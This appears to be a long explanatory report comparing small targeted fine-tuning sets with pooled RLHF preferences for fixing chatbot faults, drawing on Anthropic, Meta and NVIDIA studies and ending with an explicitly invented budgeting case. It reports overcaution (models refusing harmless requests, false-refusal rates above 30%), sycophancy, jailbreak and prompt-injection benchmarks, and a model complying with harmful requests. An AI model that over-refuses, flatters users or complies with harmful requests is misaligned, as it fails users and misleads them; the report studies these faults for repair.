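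The winning method for deception shows how carefully a targeted set may have to be built. The small model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but if a prompt contained a document giving the capital as Sydney, it would continue as if that were true. Training only on corrections could have taught it to contradict any document. So the agent paired each false statement with a true one in otherwise identical wording, and trained the model to correct the false one and continue from the true one. The agent also added ordinary formatting instructions for the model to follow. The set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, and training on it closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic's own summary gives 85%, compared with 20% for methods from human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test.

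Most of these examples came from the model itself. The agent asked the model a question without pressure, recorded the answer, and trained the model to give the same answer under pressure. About three quarters of all the methods used the model's own output in some way. This fits the idea behind LIMA, since training a model on its own output can only teach it what it can already do in other circumstances.

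Sycophancy was much harder to fix, and training on good examples alone did little. When Chen's team allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap using any permitted data and 6.0% using public data. Adding a KL term raised the figure to 18.7%. This term can train the model to match the full word probabilities of a frozen copy, such as one that hasn't seen the user's opinion. A demonstration provides only one acceptable answer. With no limits on the method, the figure was 26.4%.

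That result is discouraging for anyone planning to fix a flattering chatbot with 80 rewrites. But each condition was a single series of experiments on one model with 2 billion parameters, and the rules didn't allow new answers written by a person or a better model. Expert rewrites and a larger model might work better.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had chosen its data using this same audit, and Anthropic's full training had to address far more than ten faults.

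### How a targeted fix fails

The most common problem is a fix that works only on the cases used to develop it. Chen and colleagues had one group of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, and it made results on a third worse. Three groups worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each. Every group improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't used was close to zero. A developer who tests only on prompts like the training examples won't notice this problem, so the test set should include other formats and other ways of triggering the fault, preferably written by someone who hasn't read the training set.

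A fix can also change responses it wasn't meant to affect. The easiest way to stop harmful answers is to refuse more requests, and a model that does this scores better on benchmarks that contain only harmful requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that Chen's team rejected for excessive refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Meta's chatbots had a milder version of this problem. False refusals in internal conversations rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which Nie's team connects with overcautious safety training, and later settled at around 20%.

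Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones are the best test for over-refusal. Developers also need to limit how much over-refusal they will accept, and a strict limit can rule out large improvements. When agents worked on ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions had failed on over-refusal. The best accepted version closed 13.3% of the gap on self-harm, while the highest-scoring rejected version closed 57.8% and averaged only 1.87 on an over-refusal scale from 1 to 10. Chen's team rejected any measurable increase in over-refusal, but some developers would reasonably accept a few more refusals for that much improvement.

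Some damage is too small for the usual tests to detect. After the fixes, scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the test had 200 prompts and could only reliably detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if training had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. Some of the results share a baseline, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. Anthropic claims in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". It also wrote "preserving capability" in the blog version of the paper, but changed this to "largely preserving" in the later version, which is more accurate.

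A larger test would help, but it takes less work to give both versions of the model the same prompts and look only at those where one passes and the other fails. If 30 answers went from passing to failing and 10 went the other way, the new version is clearly worse, even if the margins of error on the two overall scores overlap.

Fixes can also work against each other. A model trained to resist pressure from users may start to ignore legitimate instructions, and one trained to admit uncertainty may stop committing to answers it knows. Among the ten faults in Chen's joint experiments, such conflicts were common but usually small. Of 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, 135 became worse at refusing to give harmful help while improving elsewhere, but only two got significantly worse on any of the ten faults. A developer who adds one patch at a time should rerun the tests for every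 earlier patch, because a test of the newest fault won't show whether an old one has returned.

The hardest faults to detect are those nobody thought to look for. After training on the 80 answers, the largest GPT-3 model no longer associated Muslims with an Islamist group. Instead, the word it used most often to describe them was "heterosexual", and for Jewish people it was "intelligent", though nobody had written an example about either. Solaiman and Dennison found these new stereotypes only because they had the model complete hundreds of open-ended sentences about religious groups and counted the words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated agents have the same limitation, because without a benchmark they have nothing to improve. Someone still has to read ordinary conversations, including ones about subjects the correction was never meant to affect.

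## When pooled feedback beats a small targeted set

A targeted set can correct only faults that someone has noticed, while pooled judgments can also work against faults nobody has named. It is hard to tell from published comparisons how much this helps, because they usually change several things at once. RLHF normally uses reinforcement learning on many preferences, while a targeted correction normally uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few demonstrations. If RLHF does better, the reason could be the kind of data, the amount of data or the training method.

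Developers can combine these three in other ways, such as fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, running DPO on 200 preference pairs about a single fault, or using reinforcement learning with a reward a programmer wrote. So a study that varies only one of the three gives little evidence about the other two.

### Early comparisons of SFT and RLHF

The experiments that made RLHF famous changed all three. Stiennon's team applied RLHF to a model fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the original's. Ouyang's team likewise found that people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the fine-tuned model it was trained from.

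In both cases, RLHF improved a model that had already been through SFT, but neither team tested whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped more. InstructGPT's RLHF stage added tens of thousands of rankings to the written answers used for SFT, so the better model had also received much more human input. In the summary project, ordinary Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, while people working for the researchers judged the summaries. A fairer test would have had those people write summaries too.

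*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summaries and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of prompts, especially those least like the training data, but it made the answers much less varied. This is a drawback for brainstorming or fiction, where users may want several different answers to one prompt.

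In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) offer one possible explanation for the better generalisation. SFT copies behaviour that people like without representing the goal behind it, while RLHF tries to infer that goal and train the model to pursue it. A model that has inferred what makes a summary good could apply this to a news article after training only on Reddit posts. But Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on limited feedback can give wrong scores to unfamiliar text, so inferring a goal helps only if the inference is right.

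### Dividing one budget between demonstrations and preferences

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) gave each model a budget of 100 to 20,000 training examples, divided between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget. All training was offline, meaning that the model learned from a fixed dataset rather than from judgments of its own new answers.

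They did this for four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The study took more than 1,000 training runs. Most of the main results come from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller models from the same families as a check.

Spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a mixture of demonstrations and preferences worked better, and the best share of preferences tended to grow with the budget. But for mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

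On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) worked about as well as training on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). Since the larger set also had more preference pairs, this suggests that the extra demonstrations had stopped helping, and they may even have made the later preference training less effective.

Training on preferences without any demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. The untuned model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to reason step by step. Training it on 10,000 preference examples produced some reasoning but little improvement in the answers. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training raised results on the mathematics test by 15–20%.

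The exact solution to the training objective shows why. Suppose an untuned model writes out its steps in 1 answer in 1,000, evaluators prefer answers with steps by 60:40, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of writing steps by about 58, but this raises the share of answers with steps to only about 5%. If a few demonstrations first raise that share to 50%, training on the same preference raises it to 98%. Lowering β helped the untuned models slightly in mathematics, as this explanation predicts.

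The results so far are based on equal prices for a demonstration and a preference. Raghavendra and colleagues also estimated real prices. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a preference 0.11 cents. For human work, they cite other researchers' figures of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference. They summarise this as a demonstration-to-preference price ratio between 1:1 and 2:1, but the figures they cite give between 0.75:1 and 1.5:1, which is less favourable to preferences.

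The exact cost ratio made little difference when the results were recalculated with demonstrations costing from ten times as much as a preference to a fifth as much. More SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference. Long answers should favour preferences further, since writing one answer took more than twice as long as comparing four, by Wu's figures.

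At these prices, 1,000 human examples cost at most about $1,000. A company that collects fewer can probably afford more ordinary annotation but lacks something else, such as experts who can write a good answer or prompts that trigger the fault.

The study has limits that matter for RLHF. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The preference training used DPO and, as a check, KTO, a related method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, but neither uses a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers, and people might have judged them differently.

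Most importantly, Raghavendra and colleagues compared two kinds of data that were both aimed at the skill being tested. They deliberately left out general collections of preferences such as Chatbot Arena votes, so their results do not show that 20,000 judgments on unrelated subjects would beat a targeted set. They also started from models with no post-training. A developer who wants to stop a finished chatbot from flattering people does not have to teach it how to answer questions, so the crossover might not come at 1,000 examples.

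### Why a reward model might help when the data are the same

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied the training method and kept the human data the same. They start from the puzzle that training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should work at least as well as training a reward model first. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about them than the comparisons do. The policy's new answers add no human judgments either, because the reward model scores them.

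Under ideal conditions, the two methods provably give the same policy. The proof assumes that training always finds the best solution and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of scoring rules. In practice, the method with a reward model usually does better, so one of these assumptions must fail in a way that affects the result.

To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with ordinary, offline DPO on human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. They used this method, online DPO, in place of reinforcement learning so that both versions used the same algorithm. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model,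 and online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller portions of the human data.

They then looked for evidence against several explanations:

| Possible reason for the advantage | What Swamy and colleagues did or observed |
|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
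| Extra answers make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the amount of online training data barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved on DPO when all the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

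Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, judging a route requires only checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Training against the reward model then has to consider only policies that do well under a simple rule. DPO has no such shortcut because it scores an answer using the policy's probability for each word, so learning to judge answers requires learning to write them.

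A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger one did no better, so judging these summaries evidently did not take a large model.

Swamy and colleagues also tested what happens when judging is no easier than producing. In one experiment, the model had to write two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Judging this way requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement, but a second round of offline training did, so the model still had room to improve.

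Both results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had to score summaries of new posts without access to the reference summaries, so its scores were probably poor, and training against poor scores would fail whether or not judging is generally easier. All the experiments also used one task and one family of models. The paper claims only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

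*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that the scores DPO produces were consistently worse than those from separate reward models.

The reason is disputed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) confirms that scores taken from a policy's own probabilities often generalise worse, especially when the answers are worded differently. But it presents evidence against the idea that this is because generating answers is harder than checking them. A policy can serve as a judge without being able to write the answers it rates highest. If the paper is right, the problem comes more from how DPO calculates a score than from the difficulty of the task. That would weaken Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but not their finding that online training worked better.

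*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on choosing actions by scoring them first, cites a theorem that also supports learning to judge. The theorem covers learning from experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With n examples, the shortfall of a policy that imitates the experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the error of a model that learns to score their actions shrinks at about 1/n. With 100 times as many examples, the shortfall from imitation falls at most tenfold, while the limit on the scoring error falls about a hundredfold.

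This advantage may not carry over to RLHF, because the theorem's scoring model learns from the rewards themselves, while an RLHF reward model learns from noisy choices. Zhu's limit for noisy choices shrinks only as 1/√n. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit for the trained policy that shrinks at the same rate, assuming a simple reward model and data that cover the relevant features. Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect pooled preferences to improve faster than demonstrations as the data grow.

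### A Greek model and a reward without evaluators

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Their Qwen model learned to do so, but it left out the final line that the prompt asked for, such as "The answer is B", in 24.1% of its answers to 5,156 test questions. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, with eight answers to each, the figure fell to 2.5%. This improvement is not evidence in favour of human feedback, though it is easy to mistake for it.

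A program, not a person, judged those answers. It checked whether the final answer was correct, the requested line was there and the model had finished within its word limit. Two other versions of the reward added checks on which language the model reasoned in, and they cut the fault to 5.6% and 2.8%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained a control model with random rewards, because earlier research had found that these can improve Qwen models. The fault remained in 22.1% of its answers, so the useful rewards caused nearly all the improvement.

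The researchers used reinforcement learning to apply a targeted correction, so the study is evidence about the training method but not about pooling people's preferences.

This result is also weaker evidence against SFT than the two percentages suggest. The original fine-tuning was not aimed at the missing line, and 24% was not a limit on what SFT could achieve. When a GPT-OSS model had the same fault in 70% of its answers, Kirouane and Petrocheilos added a small set of examples that ended correctly, equal to 2% of the training data, and the rate fell to 26%, though they do not report trying this on the Qwen model. In an earlier experiment, they trained a Qwen model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the fault appeared in 3%, 10% and 41% of answers.

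Reinforcement learning had an advantage here, though, because it trained on the model's own mistakes. A demonstration shows the model an answer with the final line but never penalises it for leaving the line out. If each answer has a 24% chance of lacking the line, about 89% of groups of eight answers contain both good and bad examples, which gives the model a direct comparison on those prompts.

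A checkable reward doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also rewarded the model for obeying an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question. Obedience rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, short of the 60% they had set in advance as the minimum for calling the behaviour trainable. They did only one training run for each version of the reward, on one model.

### Faults too rare for a random sample

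The missing line was easy to train against because it was common. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear, on average, only 0.16 times in the 16,000 answers from that experiment. Collecting preferences has the same problem. A set of 30,000 pairs contains 60,000 answers, so the fault would appear 0.6 times on average, and there is a 55% chance that it would never appear.

A pair helps correct the fault only if one answer shows it and the evaluator chooses the other. The table shows what 30,000 random pairs would contain, assuming each answer has the same independent chance of showing the fault and evaluators choose the answer without it 60% of the time.

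| Share of answers with the fault | Expected pairs where only one answer has it | Chance that most of those verdicts go against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,400 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 594 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | About 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | About 54% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | Usually no such verdicts |

Real samples can be worse, because many faults depend on the prompt. If a question about mixing two medicines leads the model to give dangerous advice every time, both answers the evaluator compares will contain the fault, and the choice between them shows only which was better written.

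Collecting more random pairs is expensive. Finding about 80 examples of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers would take 4 million pairs, which would cost about $2.7 million at 67 cents each. Once someone has found prompts that trigger the fault, 80 corrected answers might cost a few hundred dollars, or more if only a specialist can write them. Finding the prompts is most of the work. Developers can search conversations and complaints for them, as Meta did for its Hindi replies, or ask testers to provoke the fault.

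Reinforcement learning needs examples of the fault too, even if the reward model scores it correctly. With one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 unlabelled prompts, a fault at this rate would appear 0.3 times on average. With 64 answers to each prompt, as in DeepSeek's mathematics project, it would appear about 20 times, still very few among 2 million answers.

Pooling feedback can reduce a fault that never appears in the data. A chatbot that occasionally tells someone to stop taking a medicine may be showing the same overconfidence that evaluators mark down in thousands of ordinary answers. If the reward model has learned to penalise overconfidence in general, training may also make the dangerous advice rarer. A developer can't assume this without testing the chatbot on prompts that elicit such advice.

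Pooling has a clear advantage when faults are common and numerous. Suppose a chatbot has 200 minor faults, each in 1 answer in 200. Targeted sets of 80 examples per fault would take 16,000 examples in total, and someone would first have to notice and describe every fault. A random set of 30,000 pairs contains about 300 useful comparisons for each fault, and nobody has to describe the faults. The verdicts would be noisier than if each fault appeared alone, because the average answer would contain one fault and evaluators would often be weighing one fault against another. But most of the 200 might be things like a slightly pompous opening or an unnecessary table, which no developer would think worth a targeted set.

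### Whether single errors are tolerable

Correcting a model through pooled feedback means letting the fault happen first, often many times. This is acceptable in what Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* calls a low-stakes setting, where any small number of decisions has little effect. Christiano uses the idea to separate finding a good training objective from making sure that a model pursues it reliably. In a low-stakes setting, a developer can concentrate on the objective, because occasional failures to pursue it do little harm.

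The total harm from a chatbot's fault depends on how often it occurs, how long it lasts and how much harm each instance does. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, 1 in 1,000 has a particular fault, and collecting feedback and retraining take 30 days. Users will see 30,000 faulty answers before the correction arrives. If the fault is a pompous opening that wastes ten seconds, they lose about 83 hours in total, which is little time spread over 30 million answers. If the fault is a wrong dose of medicine and 1% of users follow the advice, 300 people take the wrong dose, and 30 still would if the correction took 3 days instead of 30.

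Someone also has to notice the fault and be able to correct it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a user who had already acted on impulse with the model's encouragement may not have been able to undo the result. In Wen's experiments, a single wrong answer was harmless, but evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, so more of the same feedback would not have corrected the problem. A fault can therefore be unsuitable for pooled correction even if each occurrence is low-stakes.

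A small targeted set is better when single errors are serious, because it can correct a fault before users encounter it, but it can't show that the fault is gone. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers to a certain kind of prompt, a developer would need about 300,000 test answers without a failure. Few developers will have that many suitable prompts. When one mistake could kill someone or destroy a company's records, a person or a separate program should check the action before it happens, no matter how the developer trained the model.

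### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | What it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,000 examples, starting from an untuned model | Demonstrations | Good for models under 10 billion parameters. Untested for faults in finished chatbots. |
| Several thousand examples or more | Mostly preferences, after some demonstrations | Good within the same limits, but the gain in mathematics was modest, and all the data concerned the skill being tested. |
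| The model rarely produces the kind of answer wanted | Demonstrations first | Good. The problem appeared with both DPO and KTO, and the mathematics explains it. |
| People can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one | Preferences with a separate reward model and training on new answers | Moderate. Online training clearly won on summaries, but the reason is disputed. |
| Many common faults that nobody has listed | Pooled preferences | Moderate. The arithmetic is favourable, and the early RLHF results fit it, but they changed several things at once. |
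| Users need varied answers to the same prompt | Demonstrations, or lighter preference training | Moderate. One direct comparison found much less variety after RLHF. |
| A fault in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers | A targeted set | Strong for random samples of about 30,000 pairs. Weaker if the fault resembles common ones. |
| A program can detect the fault | A targeted rule, used as a reward | Moderate. The Greek study had a good control but only one model and one run for each reward. |
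| Most evaluators make the same mistake | Verified answers or a targeted set | Strong that more votes won't help. Less certain how well a small set will. |
| A single error could cause serious or permanent harm | A targeted set, plus a check outside the model | Based on reasoning about risk. No experiment here compares the two sides. |

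## Combining both in one training cycle

A developer usually needs both methods, because most chatbots have common faults that call for pooled feedback and rare or serious ones that call for targeted sets. Meta's CharacterFlywheel project used both methods in every version of its AI characters.

### One turn of Meta's cycle

Each cycle started with conversations from the deployed version. Nie and colleagues removed private and unsafe material, then near-duplicates. They also adjusted the sample so that at least 10% came from the start of a conversation and no single character supplied more than 3%.

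Annotators then provided both kinds of signal. They ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers according to written guidelines. In a separate task, they mildly provoked a character to see whether it would break its creator's instructions. If both of its answers broke them, the annotators wrote a better one. The team filtered the pairs for differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers by those features.

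| Step | What the team used | Main kind of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | The comparisons collected so far | Diffuse |
| Supervised fine-tuning | High-scoring answers to recent prompts, examples for known faults, safety and image-tool examples, and Llama 3.1's own training data | Both |
| DPO | A small set of preference pairs on safety, images and general tasks | Targeted |
| Reinforcement learning | Recent prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers | Diffuse |
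| Offline tests | Standard benchmarks, win rates, human comparisons before the launch, and checks for named faults | Both |
| Live trial | Seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on each version | Diffuse |

Nie and colleagues describe DPO as a "small patch" for urgent safety and style fixes. They ran it before reinforcement learning, which could undo those fixes if the reward model gave higher scores to other responses. They don't report training a version without the DPO step or with the steps in another order, so the main evidence for this arrangement is that the whole cycle worked.

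### Results over 15 versions

The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024. Evaluators preferred version 2 to GPT-4o 38.5% of the time, and this rose to 46.2% for version 7. Each version beat its predecessor only narrowly, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the five wins after version 2 add up to a predicted win rate of about 44.7% for version 7 against GPT-4o, close to the actual result.

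After the launch, the team compared each new version with the one in use. The table gives the percentage change in engagement, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 |
| 12 | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 |
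| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures, according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although their text says seven. Only four of the six improved both by more than the margin of error. Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as the whole version's gain. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which the team calls the main source of that version's gain. Versions 11, 13 and 14 are better evidence of the training's effect.

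Version 14 also complicates the stopping rule that the team adopted after version 12 failed. The team writes that versions 13 to 15 kept their win rates below 65%, but version 14 scored 68.1% on users' prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version.

The targeted annotation also seems to have worked. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which the team credits to annotators labelling and rewriting such answers. On a broader test, the rate fell only from about 27% to 16%. General ability suffered, even though the team mixed in Llama's original training data. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test and 66.6% on a programming test, while the comparable Llama model scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

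All of this was meant to increase engagement, which is not the same as benefiting users. Engagement rises when someone writes to a character more often, but they may do so because they enjoy its company or because they are lonely and it has become a substitute for friends. The team screened for unsafe content but reported no measure of whether users were better off. A developer with a different goal could keep most of the cycle but would need to measure that goal in the live trial, and it is much harder to measure how much users benefit than to count their messages.

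### Prompts and reward models that go out of date

The cycle has to repeat partly because its data becomes outdated. Meta increased engagement depth by 10.6% when it used newer prompts from the latest model's traffic, and this required no new human judgments.

A likely reason for the gain is that each prompt contained a fixed conversation, and training changed only the final reply. If an older version of the policy wrote the earlier turns, the current one is trained to continue conversations it would no longer have.

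Reward models also became outdated quickly. The table shows how often they correctly predicted annotators' choices in each new batch, before and after the team added that batch to the training data. Annotators judged existing conversations in the "written-out" comparisons and talked to the character themselves in the "live chat" comparisons.

| New batch, 2024 | Written-out, before | Written-out, after | Live chat, before | Live chat, after |
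|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

A reward model's accuracy on live chats had fallen close to chance about a month after its last update. Retraining restored its accuracy without making it less accurate on older batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

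Some of the drop may have come from differences between batches, such as which annotators worked on them, rather than from changes in the chatbot. Either way, a reward model's accuracy on held-out data from the batch it was trained on doesn't reliably predict how well it will do next month.

### Finding repairs in a pile of complaints

Meta's team knew about the Hindi fault because it was conspicuous, but most complaints are harder to classify. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) sorted 495 thumbs-down reactions to a chatbot that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about the company. In 26 cases (5.25%), the system had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. After reading 250 of the complaints, they estimated that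 another 3.2% arose because the system reworded the question badly before searching for documents.

The team fine-tuned a model to fix each fault. The new router was a tenth of the size of the old one, was 96% accurate and responded 70% faster. The new rewording model was 3.7% more accurate on synthetic questions modelled on the known errors. The repairs were worthwhile, but Shukla and colleagues call the two faults "major failure modes" though together they account for about 8.5% of the complaints.

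*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper, argues that complaints remain isolated observations unless developers relate them to a planned range of test conditions. The question about Canadian vacation days, for instance, should prompt tests with other countries and other kinds of leave. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a way to sort results when training phone assistants. Recognisable failures go into targeted repair sets, tasks that the assistant completes only sometimes get more weight in training, and unclear cases go back for review. A small sample of tasks that the assistant already does well stays in the training data so that it doesn't forget them.

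### Tracing a bad answer to the judgments behind it

Another approach starts from a bad answer and looks for the preference comparisons that taught the model to give it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) represent each comparison by the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. They then search for the closest comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the features of the bad answer.

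In one example, a model told someone with a job interview at a coffee shop to wear leggings or high-rise jeans. The method traced this advice to a comparison in which an evaluator had preferred a similar answer for someone who wanted casual clothes. The evaluator's choice was reasonable in that context, so deleting the comparison could make other answers worse.

The method therefore has two stages. The first stage reduces the influence of the traced comparisons on the reward model by running training on them in reverse (*unlearning*). The second trains the policy against the altered reward model, only on prompts it answered badly. A KL penalty keeps its answers to the other prompts close to what they were.

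The team tried this on four combinations of model and dataset, using 500 extra prompts each time. Between 24% and 29% of the answers were unsatisfactory, and the method made the reward model unlearn about 2% of its data. On new prompts, the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model rose by 4 to 13 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4. Without the KL penalty, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model on 84% to 92% of the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory answers, but on only 32% to 46% of all 500, so the repair made the answers worse overall.

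Liu and colleagues don't report what happens when they unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than from finding the right data. The models had at most 7 billion parameters.

Tracing has also worked on a fault caused by bad labels. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distraction. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity, then ranked the training pairs by how well they matched that change. The top pairs were mostly harmful requests with compliance labeled as better than refusal. Reversing the labels on 30,000 pairs cut the fault by 78%, but also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

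The same method did not reduce sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which removed 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs. The paper concludes that the cause is spread thinly through the data, though the ranking may have missed the pairs that mattered. Either way, developers have little reason to expect that deleting suspicious comparisons will stop a chatbot from flattering users.

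### Joining corrections with an imperfect reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, tested a similar combination on Atari games and simulated driving. The reward described the goal only roughly. A labeller watched short stretches of play and could replace bad actions with better ones on at most 1% of the steps.

Training alternated between the corrections and the rough reward. The first phase raised the value of each corrected action until it exceeded the alternatives by a set margin. The second trained on the reward while maintaining that margin. It also used a recent copy of the model to label uncorrected steps, which kept the new model close to what it had already learned.

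In the Boxing game, the average score was 2 with the reward alone, 25 with corrections alone, and 62 with both, close to the simulated labeller's 66. The combination beat the labeller in Seaquest. In Hero, however, the combination with the smaller set of corrections scored 17,863, compared with 19,414 for the reward alone.

Most of the labellers were simulated, but a small test used real people, who gave fewer than 500 corrections. The rough reward had never properly rewarded rescuing divers, yet the trained agent's submarine rescued 3.2 per game, compared with 2.1 when the agent only imitated the same corrections.

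Jiang and colleagues suggest that the combination works because the two signals tend to be wrong in different situations. This difference would help with chatbots too. If the same evaluators compare answers and write the corrections, a misconception they share will affect both the comparisons and the corrections. Having different people write the corrections makes this less likely.

### An invented case with 20,000 complaints

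The following case is invented, including its results. A chatbot gives 40 million answers a month, and users give 20,000 of them a thumbs-down. The team has $20,000 for annotation, which it ends up dividing like this:

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two readers for each of 600 complaints, at $1 a reading | $1,200 |
| 300 corrected tables at $2 | $600 |
| 600 replies to business plans at $8 | $4,800 |
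| 12,000 comparisons at 67 cents | $8,040 |
| 3,000 verdicts on saved copies of the new model | $2,010 |
| 5,000 comparisons of the new model's answers | $3,350 |

*Sorting.* The readers agree that 54 of the 600 complaints (9%) are about tables returned with missing rows. Another 30 (5%) are about business plans that the chatbot praised without mentioning a fatal flaw. The readers can't name a common cause for the other 516, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that such a large remainder is normal. Allowing for sampling error, the table fault accounts for roughly 1,340 to 2,260 of all the complaints, and the mistaken praise for roughly 650 to 1,350. If the readers had often disagreed about which complaints belonged to a fault, the team would have needed to define it more narrowly before paying for examples.

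Complaints about missing table rows don't show how common the fault is, so the team runs a program that counts rows in ordinary traffic. It finds the fault in 1 of every 2,000 answers. The 12,000 comparisons contain 24,000 answers, so on random prompts only about 12 would have missing rows. That is too few to rely on, which justifies a targeted set. If the fault had appeared in 1 answer in 100, the comparisons would have contained about 240 examples, and the team could have skipped the set. The same program can penalise missing rows during reinforcement learning.

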